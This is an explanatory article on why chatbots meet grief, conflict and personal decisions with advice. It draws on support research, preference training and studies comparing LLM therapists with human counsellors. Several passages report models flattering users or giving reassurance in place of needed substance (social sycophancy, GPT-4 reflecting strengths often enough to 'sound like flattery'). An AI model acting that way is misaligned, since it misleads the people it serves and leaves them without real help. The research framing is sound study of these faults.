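# Why language models answer distress, conflict and personal decisions with problem-solving

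## What a problem-solving reply is, and what else a person may want

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue a text plausibly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let people exchange messages with such a model, and people bring them grief, quarrels and hard choices as well as homework and spreadsheets. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of US adults, and more than one in eight adolescents and young adults, used these systems for mental health support.

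Researchers have complained that chatbots too often answer messages about distress, conflict or personal decisions with a *problem-solving reply*, one that consists mainly of advice, options, steps or a plan for changing the situation. Sometimes the person hoped for that and sometimes not, and the message may give little sign either way.

### One message and three replies

Suppose someone types this to a chatbot:

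> My sister hasn't spoken to me since Dad's funeral in June. I've written to her twice and heard nothing. It's her birthday on Sunday.

The message mentions a death, a quarrel and perhaps a decision about Sunday, but contains no question. The table gives three possible replies and labels each sentence using a list of ten "tactics". Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) drew up the list in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* to code supportive messages phrase by phrase.

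| Reply | Sentence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Send her a short birthday card and leave the quarrel out of it. | Advice |
| | If she doesn't answer, give it a month before you write again. | Advice |
| | Families often fall out after a parent dies, over money or over who did the caring. | Information |
| Emotional support | I'm so sorry. | Emotional expression |
| | You've written twice, and all you've had back is silence. | Paraphrasing |
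| | Of course that hurts, so soon after losing your dad. | Validation |
| Exploration | You've written twice, and now her birthday is coming up. | Paraphrasing |
| | What happened between the two of you at the funeral? | Questioning |
| | Do you want to work out what to do about Sunday, or mostly to talk about how this has been? | Questioning |

*Emotional support* here means a reply that expresses understanding and acceptance of the person's feelings without trying to change the situation. *Exploration* means open questions and reflections used to find out what happened, how the person feels and what they want. Researchers call each such approach a *support strategy*.

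Real replies mix these moves, so *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (Star, Aquilina and Lin, 2026) allowed up to three labels per reply. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) uses a "deletion test" to judge what a mixed reply mainly consists of. Raters mentally delete every purely supportive sentence and ask whether the rest still helps the person towards their goal. In the paper's example, someone has lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. If the reply offers company and time to process the news, almost nothing is left after the deletion.

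The same test works in reverse. If "I'm so sorry" comes before the advice about the card, removing the advice and the information leaves only those three words, so it is still a problem-solving reply with a kind opening.

The order of advice and questions also matters. A reply might recommend the card and then ask what happened at the funeral. If the person answers that they shouted at their sister beside the grave, a card that leaves out the quarrel would look like a refusal to apologise, but the reply has already suggested one. Advice given before anyone has explored the situation is *premature problem-solving*, even if a question follows it.

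Gueorguieva and colleagues collected replies to 101 support-seeking Reddit posts from three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5) and from people with a background in psychology. Depending on the model, 88% to 92% of replies contained paraphrase and validation followed by advice, information or more paraphrase. The same sequence fitted 61% of the human replies. Only 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained a question, but the study allowed only one reply per post, so the model could not have read an answer.

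### Kinds of support

Psychologists sorted support into kinds long before chatbots, and the most common split is into emotional, informational and practical support. In the sister's case, a friend who listens and says the silence must hurt gives emotional support. A friend who explains how estranged siblings tend to make contact again, or suggests a card, gives informational support, which includes advice. A cousin who drives over with a letter gives practical support, which researchers also call tangible or instrumental. A chatbot comes closest to practical support when it drafts the card.

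Many of the studies use a finer scheme, Cutrona and Suhr's Social Support Behavior Code, which groups 23 behaviours into five categories, according to *Exploring How People Affected by Methamphetamine Exchange Social Support Through Online Interactions*. The two categories not covered above are network support, which gives a person a sense of belonging, and esteem support, which covers compliments, validation and relief from blame.

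Studies that classify validation differently are hard to compare. The code puts "anyone would feel that way" under esteem, while *Social support and psychological well-being in younger and older adults* treats esteem support as another name for emotional support, so two teams could count the same reply differently. The code, as Star and colleagues apply it, also has no place for exploration, because none of their twelve labels is for a question.

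People who turn to chatbots in distress want informational support. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental-health concerns who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Participants rated the importance of seven qualities in a reply on a five-point scale. Practical guidance averaged 4.31, being asked what kind of help they wanted 4.07, and emotional warmth 3.99, the lowest of the seven. The gaps are small, and people who mainly want warmth may not turn to chatbots, but the ratings suggest that advice can be welcome when someone is upset.

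### Why people rarely say which kind they want

The message about the sister contains no request, and people often don't ask for what they want even when talking to someone they know well. In *Predictors of Support-Seeking During Stress Discussions of Older Adult Couples*, Xie and Feeney (2025) recorded 211 couples, married for 41 years on average, while one partner spent seven minutes discussing a current worry with the other. Observers rated how much that partner asked outright for comfort, asked outright for help, hinted at wanting comfort, and hinted at wanting help, each from 1 (never) to 5 (consistently). All four averages fell between 1.3 and 1.6.

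Xie and Feeney point out that asking can make people feel weak, indebted or a burden. These feelings may deter people less when they ask a machine. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62.4% of participants said they turned to AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry another person. Findings about couples may therefore be a poor predictor of how openly people ask a chatbot for what they want.

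Hints are harder to read in a text chat. *From Offline to Online*, a study of Chinese single mothers, describes a theory in which people seek support indirectly by complaining about a situation, sighing or sulking. Of these, only complaining is visible in typed text. "It's her birthday on Sunday" could be a hint that the person wants a plan, or the detail that hurts most this week.

Even an explicit question may not show what a person wants. *CHQ-SocioEmo* lists the health question "Is that reason for worrying?" as an example under emotional support, although it is worded as a request for a fact. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend who asks "did I mess up" and may want either an honest answer or comfort.

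Cheng and colleagues also found that expectations depend on who is answering. They wrote 48 statements that sought reassurance without asking for it. Crowdworkers who judged what the speaker wanted from another person chose comfort or reassurance 94% of the time. Others imagined saying the same things to an AI system, and they expected comfort or reassurance 58% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the wording of the task, since one group judged what a speaker was seeking and the other said what they would expect.

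The wording of a message gives clues about whether a person wants to vent or get advice. Chi and colleagues compared 178,858 Reddit posts by 14,040 people who had each written in both venting and advice forums. They used more all-or-nothing language and more words of distress when venting, and wrote more tentatively when seeking advice. But these are average differences, and they may not appear in the single message a model has to answer. The three flat sentences about the sister, for example, would fit either forum.

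### Three claims that critics run together

"Chatbots just try to fix things" can mean that chatbots advise too much, advise too early, or treat the situation as a problem with a solution. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

Judging whether models advise too much requires a comparison, such as with how much human supporters advise or with what the person asked for. Star and colleagues fed Reddit posts piece by piece to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, and found advice in 58.9% of its replies. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the model advised too much, because some of the posters wanted advice.

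Testing when a model starts giving advice requires a different experiment. People tell a chatbot about their situation gradually. To imitate this, Star and colleagues cut 469 posts into fragments, typically five per post and about 23 words each, and sent them one at a time. A model that offers a plan after the first fragment has seen perhaps a fifth of the story. An experiment that presents the complete post and collects a single reply can detect advice given without questions, but it leaves the model less to ask about and can't show what the model would have done in a conversation. Using fragments also has a limitation, because they arrive in a fixed order and the model's questions never change what it learns next.

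The claim about solutions concerns how a reply frames the trouble, so counting pieces of advice can't settle it. "What have you tried so far?" contains no advice but assumes that something will work, while "Let yourself miss him this weekend" is advice that doesn't fix anything. There may be no solution, since no card can bring the father back and the sister may have made up her mind.

A model can have any one of these faults without the others. A model that asks four careful questions and then gives a twelve-step plan has waited long enough but given too much advice. A first reply consisting only of "Call her" gives advice too early, but hardly too much of it.

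### How developers make an assistant

Developers train an assistant in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict each next word or part of a word in web pages, books and other text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but hasn't been specifically trained to answer messages. Given the message about the sister, it might write another paragraph of the same post or a stranger's comment underneath it.

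*Supervised fine-tuning* turns the pretrained model into one that replies to messages. Developers collect instructions and messages, pair each with an example reply written by a person or another model, and train the model to imitate the examples. The training works much as it does in pretraining, but on a far smaller and more selective set of texts. The model learns the form of the examples as well as their content, including how long they are, what tone they take, whether they use lists and whether they ask anything back.

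In *preference optimisation* the model learns from comparisons. Raters, who may be people or other models, see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. In the classic version developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives every reply a score. They fit the scores so that the gap between two replies predicts which one raters will prefer. The usual formula for the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

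P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a reply that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The assistant then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

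A pairwise choice records which reply a rater preferred, but not why. If a rater prefers the advice about the card to the exploratory questions, the record does not show whether the rater liked the suggestion, the length or the confident tone. The rater is also often someone other than the person with the sister.

Outsiders can study the stages of training separately only if developers publish the model from each one. Ariel and Laban could do this with OLMo-2, an open family of models, but not with proprietary models, whose developers do not release the base versions.

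### Too much advice and too much comfort

Critics accuse general-purpose language models of opposite faults. *CARE* (2026), which describes a model adapted to the style of trained counsellors, says they "tend to produce generic reassurance or directive advice". Related research on *social sycophancy*, the excessive affirmation of a user's feelings, framing or actions, focuses on the reassurance.

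Ariel and Laban tested 18 models for both faults, collecting one reply from each model to each of 230 scenarios they wrote. In 65 scenarios, a distressed person also faced a hard practical constraint. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, offered comfort at the expense of the practical answer in 53.8% of them. In another 35 scenarios, the person wanted only empathy, and the same model offered unrequested problem-solving in 34.3% of them. Ariel and Laban call this second fault *reverse displacement*.

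GPT-4o, a much stronger model, also failed in both directions. Its reverse displacement rate was 15.2%, or about five replies. It also gave reassurance or encouragement instead of substance in 17.0% of all 130 scenarios with a hard constraint, mostly where the person showed no distress and had a plan that could not work. The newer GPT-5.4 had a reverse displacement rate of 5.7%, or two replies out of 35, and gave reassurance instead of substance in 0.0% of the hard-constraint scenarios. On this benchmark, at least, both faults have become rarer in OpenAI's larger models.

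Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count. Chi and colleagues studied GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, and found each of three soothing behaviours in 80% to 93% of its replies to Reddit posts. Behaviours that agreed with the user's side of the story or heightened its emotion appeared in 19% to 40%. None of the study's nine categories covers advice, so if a soothing reply included a ten-point plan, the study would record the comfort but not the plan.

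A reply can also contain both advice and comfort. Star and colleagues found validation in 55.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and advice in 58.9%. Those shares total more than 100%, so at least 14.6% of the replies contained both, if the labels are right. The labelling model assigned validation more freely than two human annotators did, so that minimum is uncertain.

However, mixed replies cannot explain the results of Ariel and Laban, because their raters looked for replies in which one kind of content replaced the other. Some models comfort a person who needs a practical answer and give a plan to someone who only wanted to be heard.

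## What research on support between people says about advice

Psychologists and communication researchers studied advice from friends, spouses and therapists long before people brought personal problems to chatbots. Their findings are more favorable to advice than critics of chatbots often suggest, and differ on how much comfort helps. These critics base their standard for a good reply on this research, but often simplify it to mean that comfort is good and advice is bad.

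### Matching support to the trouble

In 1990 the psychologists Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell proposed the theory of *optimal matching*. As the National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* describes it, support helps people judge and cope with a stressful event only to the extent that its type fits the demands of that event. The right type depends mostly on whether the person can change the situation. If they can, advice should help. Otherwise, the theory predicts that emotional support will work better (Shu et al., 2021). The person whose sister has stopped speaking to them can decide what to do about Sunday but can't bring their father back, so the theory implies that they need some of each.

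Studies of married couples have given the theory limited support. In one, sixty people told their husband or wife about a stressful event, and observers rated how much control they had over it. The researchers counted five types of support in the spouse's replies. How controllable the event was affected people's opinion of the information they got, which included advice, but not their opinion of the other four types, which included comfort. If that result holds, a listener who doesn't know what the person can change is safer offering comfort than advice.

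Researchers have also tested matching by comparing the support with what the person had just said, so that comfort matches a disclosure of feelings and information matches a request for information. A study of 59 couples found partial evidence that people saw their spouses as more sensitive when the support matched in this way.

Matching support to the situation can conflict with matching it to what the person says. Someone who can resit an exam next month has a problem they can act on, but they may have phoned a friend to cry. If the friend replies with a revision plan, researchers will approve of it if they judge it by the situation, but not if they judge it by what the caller said.

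### Advice before or after comfort and questions

In *When Should Advice Be Given?*, Feng (2014) tested a model in which a supporter first comforts the person, then asks about the problem and helps to analyse it, and only then gives advice. She recruited 572 students in the United States and 540 in China. Each read the transcript of a conversation and imagined having it with a friend. In some transcripts the student had failed an important exam, and in others they wanted a raise in an underpaid part-time job.

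Feng wrote eleven versions of each conversation. The advice stayed the same, but comfort and questions came before it, after it or not at all. Students rated the quality of the advice and how likely they would be to follow it on scales from 1 to 7.

| What else the friend did | Average rating | Before the advice | After the advice | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Quality of advice | 5.74 | 5.49 | 5.15 |
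| | Intention to follow it | 5.31 | 4.93 | 4.81 |
| Questions and analysis | Quality of advice | 5.76 | 5.15 | 5.21 |
| | Intention to follow it | 5.28 | 4.96 | 4.82 |

Offering comfort before advice raised the advice's quality rating by 0.59 points compared with no comfort. That is a little over half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Asking questions first had a similar effect. When the friend did both, comfort followed by questions scored about half a point higher on each scale than the reverse order.

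Asking questions after giving advice did not raise the advice's quality rating. This is close to a direct test of premature problem-solving, and it suggests that a supporter can't make up for early advice by asking "what happened?" at the end. However, even advice without comfort averaged 5.15 out of 7, so the students generally thought well of it.

The experiment can't show whether the friend should have given advice at all, because every version included some. The student in the transcript had also said that they didn't know what to do, which is close to asking for a suggestion. And because the advice was fixed, the friend couldn't use the answers to their questions to improve it. That is the main reason for asking questions in a real conversation, so Feng may have underestimated their value. On the other hand, the students only imagined the conversation, and when Feng first tested the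 model in 2009, with European American participants, questions brought no clear benefit.

In *The Influence of Emotional Support Quality on Advice Evaluation and Outcomes* (2017), 228 people discussed a current problem with a friend. The better the friend's emotional support, the more polite they found the friend's advice, which in turn affected how well they received it. But the friends were not assigned to give better or worse support, so the advice may have seemed more polite because people who comfort well are also more tactful advisers.

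### Why advice can hurt or miss

Researchers have proposed several ways advice can go wrong, including by implying incompetence. *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, a paper on children, explains this using attribution theory, which concerns how people explain events. A child who gets help without asking wonders why. Children know that people tend to offer such help when they think someone is struggling because of low ability, so the child concludes that this is what the helper thinks of them. Adults may reason similarly. Telling someone to send a birthday card could suggest that they hadn't thought of it.

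This is what researchers mean when they call advice a threat to *face*, the favourable image of ourselves that we want others to accept. According to *Dysfunctional Social Support*, people easily detect such slights, and just noticing that someone is supporting them can make them feel incompetent.

Advice can also threaten a person's autonomy, because it puts some pressure on them to follow it. In interviews for *Intrusive social support among Black and White individuals with type 2 diabetes*, people generally disliked relatives and friends telling them what to do, even if they found it helpful. They welcomed comfort they hadn't asked for, but their reactions to unrequested information and practical help varied.

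Another risk is that the adviser doesn't know enough. Feng cites work by the communication researcher Erina MacGeorge and colleagues, who point out that advice given without asking about the situation is likely to fit it badly or to repeat something the person has already tried or planned. This can happen even when the person has asked for advice.

Early advice may then prevent the missing facts from coming out. Once someone has suggested sending a card, it is polite to respond to the suggestion. The person being advised might reply that their sister has moved and they don't have her address, and the conversation turns to finding it. They may never say that they shouted at her beside the grave. This explanation is plausible, but Feng's experiment couldn't test it because her transcripts were already complete.

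The timing of advice also matters. Acute stress tends to weaken working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. A person who has just had bad news may be unable to compare six options, or may not want to. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, note that people are not open to a new perspective soon after an upsetting event, which is when they do most of their talking about it.

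These mechanisms may not all apply to chatbots. Any adviser who lacks relevant facts will give worse advice, but advice threatens face only if the recipient cares what the adviser thinks of them.

### The urge to fix

The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed *motivational interviewing*, a counselling style for people who have mixed feelings about a change, such as drinking less. They warn counsellors about the "righting reflex", their term for the urge to fix whatever seems wrong in someone's life.

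A client who is unsure about changing their drinking already knows reasons for and against it. If the counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it, saying that the drinking isn't that bad or that all their friends drink. People are influenced by what they hear themselves say, so the client may leave more attached to drinking than before. Miller and Rollnick therefore advise counsellors to draw out the client's own reasons for changing. Counsellors may still give advice, preferably after asking permission, and should then ask what the client makes of it.

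Researchers have since used ideas from motivational interviewing to rate chatbot transcripts, but its warning applies to some conversations better than others. If someone can't decide whether to write to their sister again, pushing them either way could produce the argument that Miller and Rollnick describe. The warning is less relevant to someone who misses their father, because they have no change to make.

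Ordinary people also feel the urge to fix problems. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 US adults to support a language model that played someone facing a hardship, such as a lost job or a death in the family. Each participant had three conversations of about four minutes. The researchers classed 22% of participants' messages as "misattuned", a category that covers unrequested advice, dismissing the other person's feelings and turning the conversation to oneself.

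After their first conversation, some participants watched two instructional videos that together lasted about a minute and a half. They reduced their advice-giving by 0.56 standard deviations relative to a control group. Personal feedback from a language model reduced it by 0.57, and the videos and feedback together by 0.88. The habit weakened so quickly that it probably doesn't come from a lack of concern. Participants' self-reported empathy was also unrelated to how well they expressed empathy.

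But Kumar and colleagues had instructed the simulated person to want to feel heard, so the study's design made advice a fault. If that person had instead wanted a plan for finding work, a participant who only validated the person's feelings would have been unhelpful.

### The case for solving the problem

The best evidence for problem-solving comes from the treatment of depression. In *problem-solving therapy*, a therapist teaches people to define a problem, think of several solutions, choose one, try it and check the result. Across 27 comparisons in randomised trials, people who had this therapy ended up 0.79 standard deviations less depressed than people in control groups, which is a large effect. But the average was only 0.34 in the nine comparisons with a low risk of bias, and correcting for trials that researchers probably never published lowered it to 0.28. At that size, about 12 people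 need the therapy for one more to improve substantially than would have without it.

*Problem-solving therapy for depression* (2009) pooled 21 samples and found that the therapy worked better than control groups that received only support or attention. This suggests that people needed more than to be heard.

That comparison may understate how well support works, however. In non-directive supportive therapy, the therapist listens and reflects without teaching techniques or telling the client what to do. *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024) pooled 48 randomised trials with 5,075 participants. Supportive therapy beat control conditions by 0.53 standard deviations and did 0.21 worse than other therapies. But researchers often include it only as a comparison for a therapy they favour, and some may design it to fail. In the 14 comparisons where it wasn't the control treatment,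 the gap between it and other therapies was only 0.05, small enough to be due to chance.

Solving a problem doesn't always lift a person's mood. *Problem-solving training as an active ingredient of treatment for youth depression* found four randomised trials in people aged 14 to 24, only one of which had a low risk of bias. In that trial, the training helped young people solve personal problems but did not reduce their emotional symptoms significantly more than the control treatment.

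Problem-solving therapy is also a poor model for a chatbot that answers the first message with a list of tips. Its success supports exploring problems before solving them. The therapy aims to teach clients to find their own solutions, and therapists lead up to the plan gradually. *From Conversation to Automation* (Aghakhani, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label what therapists said in 240 real sessions with family caregivers of older adults. Therapists mostly used non-directive language, such as open questions, while encouraging a positive attitude and defining the problem. They used more directive language when the sessions turned to planning and trying out a solution. GPT-4o's labels were imperfect, scoring 0.76 out of 1 against human annotators, but this order matches the therapy's manual.

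The psychologist Bernard Rimé argues that comfort brings relief but not recovery. People share 80% to 95% of their emotional experiences with someone, and most believe that talking makes the feeling fade. But Nils and Rimé report that when people compared experiences they had shared with ones they had kept secret, they said the two now upset them equally.

To find out what does help, Nils and Rimé had 89 people watch a distressing film and then talk about it with a friend or relative. The researchers had told each listener to be either warm or neutral, and either to offer a positive perspective on the film or to give no opinion. When participants watched the film again two days later, only those whose listener had offered a positive perspective showed emotional recovery. Those with a warm listener felt closer to that person and less lonely, and they thought they felt better.

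Lepore and colleagues found something similar in an earlier experiment, from 2004. People who discussed an upsetting film with someone who challenged their view of it recovered better than people who hadn't talked at all, but people who talked to a supportive listener did not. In 2000, however, Lepore and colleagues had found that people who talked about a film were less stressed by a second viewing, so the evidence on whether talking alone helps is mixed.

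The helpful listeners in Nils and Rimé's study offered a different way of seeing the film, not advice. The film was over, so there was nothing to fix. A comparable reply about the sister would be "she may be staying away because you remind her of him", while a suggestion to send her a card would be advice. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that comfort alone is enough, but it doesn't show that a plan would help people recover as a new perspective did.

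In *co-rumination*, people repeatedly talk over their problems together and dwell on the bad feelings. Research finds that it predicts closer friendships but also depression, which adds to the doubts about comfort. The link with depression could run partly in the other direction, because people who are becoming depressed have more to talk about.

In *Advisor Interaction Goals and Verbal Messages*, people who received advice rated advisers as more helpful when the advisers reported a stronger goal of solving the problem. Stronger goals of giving emotional support or getting the person to open up were not linked to higher ratings.

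### Who wants advice, and when

The kind of reply people want depends partly on which emotion they feel. In *Sense or sensibility?* (2017), 276 people imagined telling a friend on the phone about a situation that evoked sadness, anger, regret, worry or a general bad feeling. Each rated four replies: comfort alone, a new perspective alone, comfort followed by a new perspective, and a new perspective followed by comfort. They preferred the replies that included comfort. They strongly disliked a new perspective alone when the situation involved anger or sadness, but not when it involved worry or regret.

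The paper suggests that uncertainty may explain this. A worried person doesn't know what will happen and a regretful one doubts what they did, so another view might help them. Someone who is sad about a death or angry at an insult has fewer doubts to settle. The person with the silent sister could be feeling all four emotions, and the best reply may depend on whether they are thinking more about the funeral or about Sunday.

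These preferences also conflict with Rimé's findings about recovery. If comfort alone brings only brief relief, people who are sad or angry prefer the kind of reply that helps them least in the long run.

People also differ in how much they value comfort. The National Communication Association describes a laboratory study in which people received fake negative feedback on a task and then talked to their partner for eight minutes, while researchers tracked the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva. Emotional support relieved stress faster in people who generally valued it.

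The support people want also depends on their relationship with the listener. Burleson (2003) cites research in which people named emotional support as one of the things they most wanted from a close partner, and perhaps the thing they wanted most. The chatbot users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues put practical guidance first and warmth last. People may go to different listeners for different things. If so, findings about close partners will overstate how much comfort people want from a chatbot.

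The evidence on cultural differences is less clear. Researchers often describe advice as more welcome in collectivist cultures, where people put more weight on group obligations. Feng expected American students to care more than Chinese students about receiving comfort before advice. The Americans rated advice that came with comfort 0.40 points higher than the Chinese students did, but they rated all the advice higher, by 0.47 points on average, so the gap may reflect how the two groups use rating scales. Comfort and questions before the advice raised ratings in both countries. Students who saw themselves as more independent of others also gave higher ratings to advice that came with comfort or questions.

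In the diabetes interviews, Black participants found support that limited their autonomy more acceptable when they knew it came from love and care. A chatbot's advice can't easily benefit from that goodwill.

### What is left of the case against advice

None of this research justifies a general rule against giving advice to people in distress. The claim that advice harms a person's self-image rests largely on theory, interviews and imagined conversations, and problem-solving therapy helps at least some depressed people. The case against advising too early is stronger because it doesn't depend on hurt feelings. Early advice can overlook an important fact and so be wrong, even when the person wants a plan.

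How much comfort a good reply needs is less clear. People like comfort, and it brings them closer to the listener, but Nils and Rimé's participants could feel better without recovering. Researchers who ask people how supported they feel straight after a reply are measuring whether they feel better, and can easily miss whether they have recovered.

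## Transcripts compared with human counsellors

One way to judge whether language models advise too much is to count how often trained people give advice in similar conversations. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared four models playing a therapist with human therapists in 259 recorded sessions. All four models offered solutions more often than the humans did.

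The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Developers have since replaced them several times, so the study's findings about 2023 chatbots may not apply to current ones.

### How the comparison worked

The human sessions came from YouTube videos, most showing motivational interviewing, the counselling style in which counsellors learn to resist the urge to fix people's problems. Other researchers had already rated 155 of the sessions as high quality and 104 as low quality by that style's principles.

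Chiu and colleagues labelled each therapist turn with whichever of 13 behaviours it contained. Two of these, problem-solving and planning, are kinds of solution. Problem-solving means discussing ways to deal with the client's problem, and planning means working out specific steps. Six are kinds of reflection, in which the therapist restates something about the client, such as a need, an emotion or a strength. Three are open questions about the client's experiences, perspectives or emotions. The other two are normalising, which covers validation, sympathy and reassurance, and psychoeducation, which means explaining symptoms, treatments or ways of coping.

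The models wrote their turns in two settings. In the first, a model read a real session up to something the client had said and then wrote the therapist's next turn, so a human therapist had steered the conversation to that point. In the second, the model held a whole session of up to 20 turns with a *simulated client*, a language model that plays a person seeking help so that researchers can test another model. GPT-4 played every simulated client. It read the transcript of a real session and was told to act as the same person meeting a different therapist.

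Chiu and colleagues told the models to act as professional therapists and to match the conversational style of earlier therapist replies. The models may therefore have responded differently from a chatbot answering an ordinary message about a bad week.

### More solutions than even the weaker therapists

The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each of nine behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B | High-quality therapists | Low-quality therapists |
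|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | 57.8 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 34.4 | 21.2 | 30.5 |
| Planning | 57.1 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Normalising | 45.5 | 36.9 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 17.8 | 23.2 |
| Psychoeducation | 16.4 | 24.5 | 12.6 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Questions about experiences | 29.8 | 29.9 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 48.9 | 39.1 |
| Questions about emotions | 2.2 | 1.7 | 8.9 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
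| Reflections on needs | 40.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 26.2 | 20.6 |
| Reflections on emotions | 13.8 | 19.4 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 6.3 |
| Reflections on strengths | 39.1 | 32.1 | 24.0 | 21.9 | 12.8 | 6.2 |

Human therapists used problem-solving in 25.9% of their turns on average, with high- and low-quality sessions weighted equally. GPT-4's rate was 31.9 percentage points higher, and that of Llama 2 13B, the model closest to the humans, was 8.5 points higher. All four models also used more problem-solving than the low-quality therapists.

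Chiu and colleagues also report the two settings separately. The turn counts they give for each setting don't reproduce the combined figures, so they may have swapped some labels, but the main result holds either way. GPT-4 offered problem-solving in 44.2% of its turns in one setting and 61.5% in the other, and no model fell below 34% in either. Artificial clients therefore can't be the only cause of the excess.

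The gap was even wider for planning, which GPT-4 did more than three times as often as human therapists. But high- and low-quality therapists made plans about equally often, so these sessions are not evidence that planning is a sign of poor therapy.

Some of the gap may come from the models doing more in each turn. Adding up the percentages for all 13 behaviours gives an average of 3.4 behaviours per turn for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the human therapists. A turn with more behaviours is more likely to include any particular one, such as advice. Problem-solving makes up 17% of GPT-4's behaviours and 13% of the humans', a much smaller difference than in the raw percentages. GPT-4 still leaned more towards solutions than questions, with problem-solving and planning together making up 34% of its behaviours and open questions 11%, compared with 21% and 29% for the humans.

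### How reliable the labels are

Chiu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label the behaviours, giving it a definition and examples of each. They then checked its labels against 283 therapist turns that two of the researchers had labelled by hand.

They scored it with a measure called macro-F1. For each behaviour, precision is the share of turns the labeller marked that really contained the behaviour, and recall is the share of turns containing it that the labeller found. These combine into a single score:

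F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the 13 behaviours, counting rare behaviours as much as common ones. GPT-4 reached 57.7%, compared with 14.1% for random labelling. Because this is an average, it doesn't show how well GPT-4 recognised problem-solving in particular.

A labeller can still rank human and model turns correctly if it makes the same mistakes on both, but its mistakes may differ. A model's clearly worded suggestion may be easier to recognise as problem-solving than a human therapist's incomplete one, which would make the models look more inclined to advise than they were. Such an error could easily produce GPT-4's 3.4-point lead over the average therapist in reflections on emotions, but it is less likely to account for a 31.9-point gap in problem-solving.

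Chiu and colleagues also counted words from a standard psychological dictionary, a method that doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement. The models used more words about goals, problem-solving and plans, which supports the main finding.

### More reflection and more reassurance

Although the models resembled the low-quality therapists in other ways, they reflected clients' needs and strengths more often than either group of humans. GPT-4 reflected strengths in 39.1% of its turns, about three times the rate of the high-quality therapists. Chiu and colleagues doubt that a rate so much higher than good therapists' is desirable. Telling clients how resilient they are that often could start to sound like flattery.

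GPT-4 also normalised in 45.5% of its turns, more than twice as often as the high-quality therapists. The transcripts therefore support both of the usual complaints about chatbots, that they give too much advice and that they give too much reassurance. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 asked fewer questions than the human therapists, but the two Llama 2 models asked about experiences roughly as often as the therapists did.

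The paper's main conclusion, that the models often resemble low-quality therapists, is stronger than its own tally supports. Chiu and colleagues measured how often each model was closer to high-quality or low-quality therapy, averaging over how often behaviours occurred, when they first appeared and how they varied with what the client said. GPT-4 was closer to high-quality therapy in 33.7% of comparisons and to low-quality therapy in 32.1%, and the rest were unclear. Only GPT-3.5 was closer to low-quality therapy more often than to high-quality. Excessive problem-solving was one of the models' clearest faults, but it wasn't representative of their behaviour as a whole.

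### Replies to clients who shared painful feelings

Advice is hardest to defend just after someone has described a painful feeling, and the models gave it then much more often than good therapists did. After a client shared a negative emotion, high-quality therapists offered problem-solving in 12.1% of their turns and low-quality therapists in 25.9%. The rate was 37.1% for GPT-4, 35.5% for GPT-3.5 and 33.2% for Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 13B, at 24.4%, did not differ clearly from the average human therapist.

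GPT-4 reflected the client's emotions in 27.4% of these turns, the same rate as the high-quality therapists and more than twice that of the low-quality ones. But it asked about emotions in only 1.6% of them, compared with 11.8% for the high-quality therapists.

If a client said they had felt useless since losing their job, GPT-4 would, on these figures, be as likely as a good therapist to say that this sounds painful. It would be three times as likely to suggest something to do about it, and far less likely to ask what feeling useless is like. Gueorguieva and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' replies to Reddit posts.

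The study can't show how much of this advice clients asked for. Chiu and colleagues sorted client messages into six types, such as sharing an experience or gaining an insight, but none of the types is a request for advice. A message that described a painful feeling and then asked what to do would count as sharing a negative emotion, even though a suggestion would be a reasonable answer.

### Little evidence that the advice came too early

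Chiu and colleagues also recorded the turn in which each behaviour first appeared. They report that GPT-4 offered problem-solving 0.5 turns earlier than the average therapist and Llama 2 70B 0.9 turns earlier, but neither difference was statistically significant in their test.

In one setting, the models first attempted problem-solving 1.8 to 2.9 turns earlier than the human average. In the other, they did so 0.6 to 3.6 turns later, so combining the two settings hides the difference.

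GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B did offer a first plan earlier, about two to three turns before the average therapist. Chiu and colleagues take this as another resemblance to low-quality therapy, but in their data high-quality therapists first made plans earlier than low-quality therapists, at turn 11.5 compared with turn 12.4.

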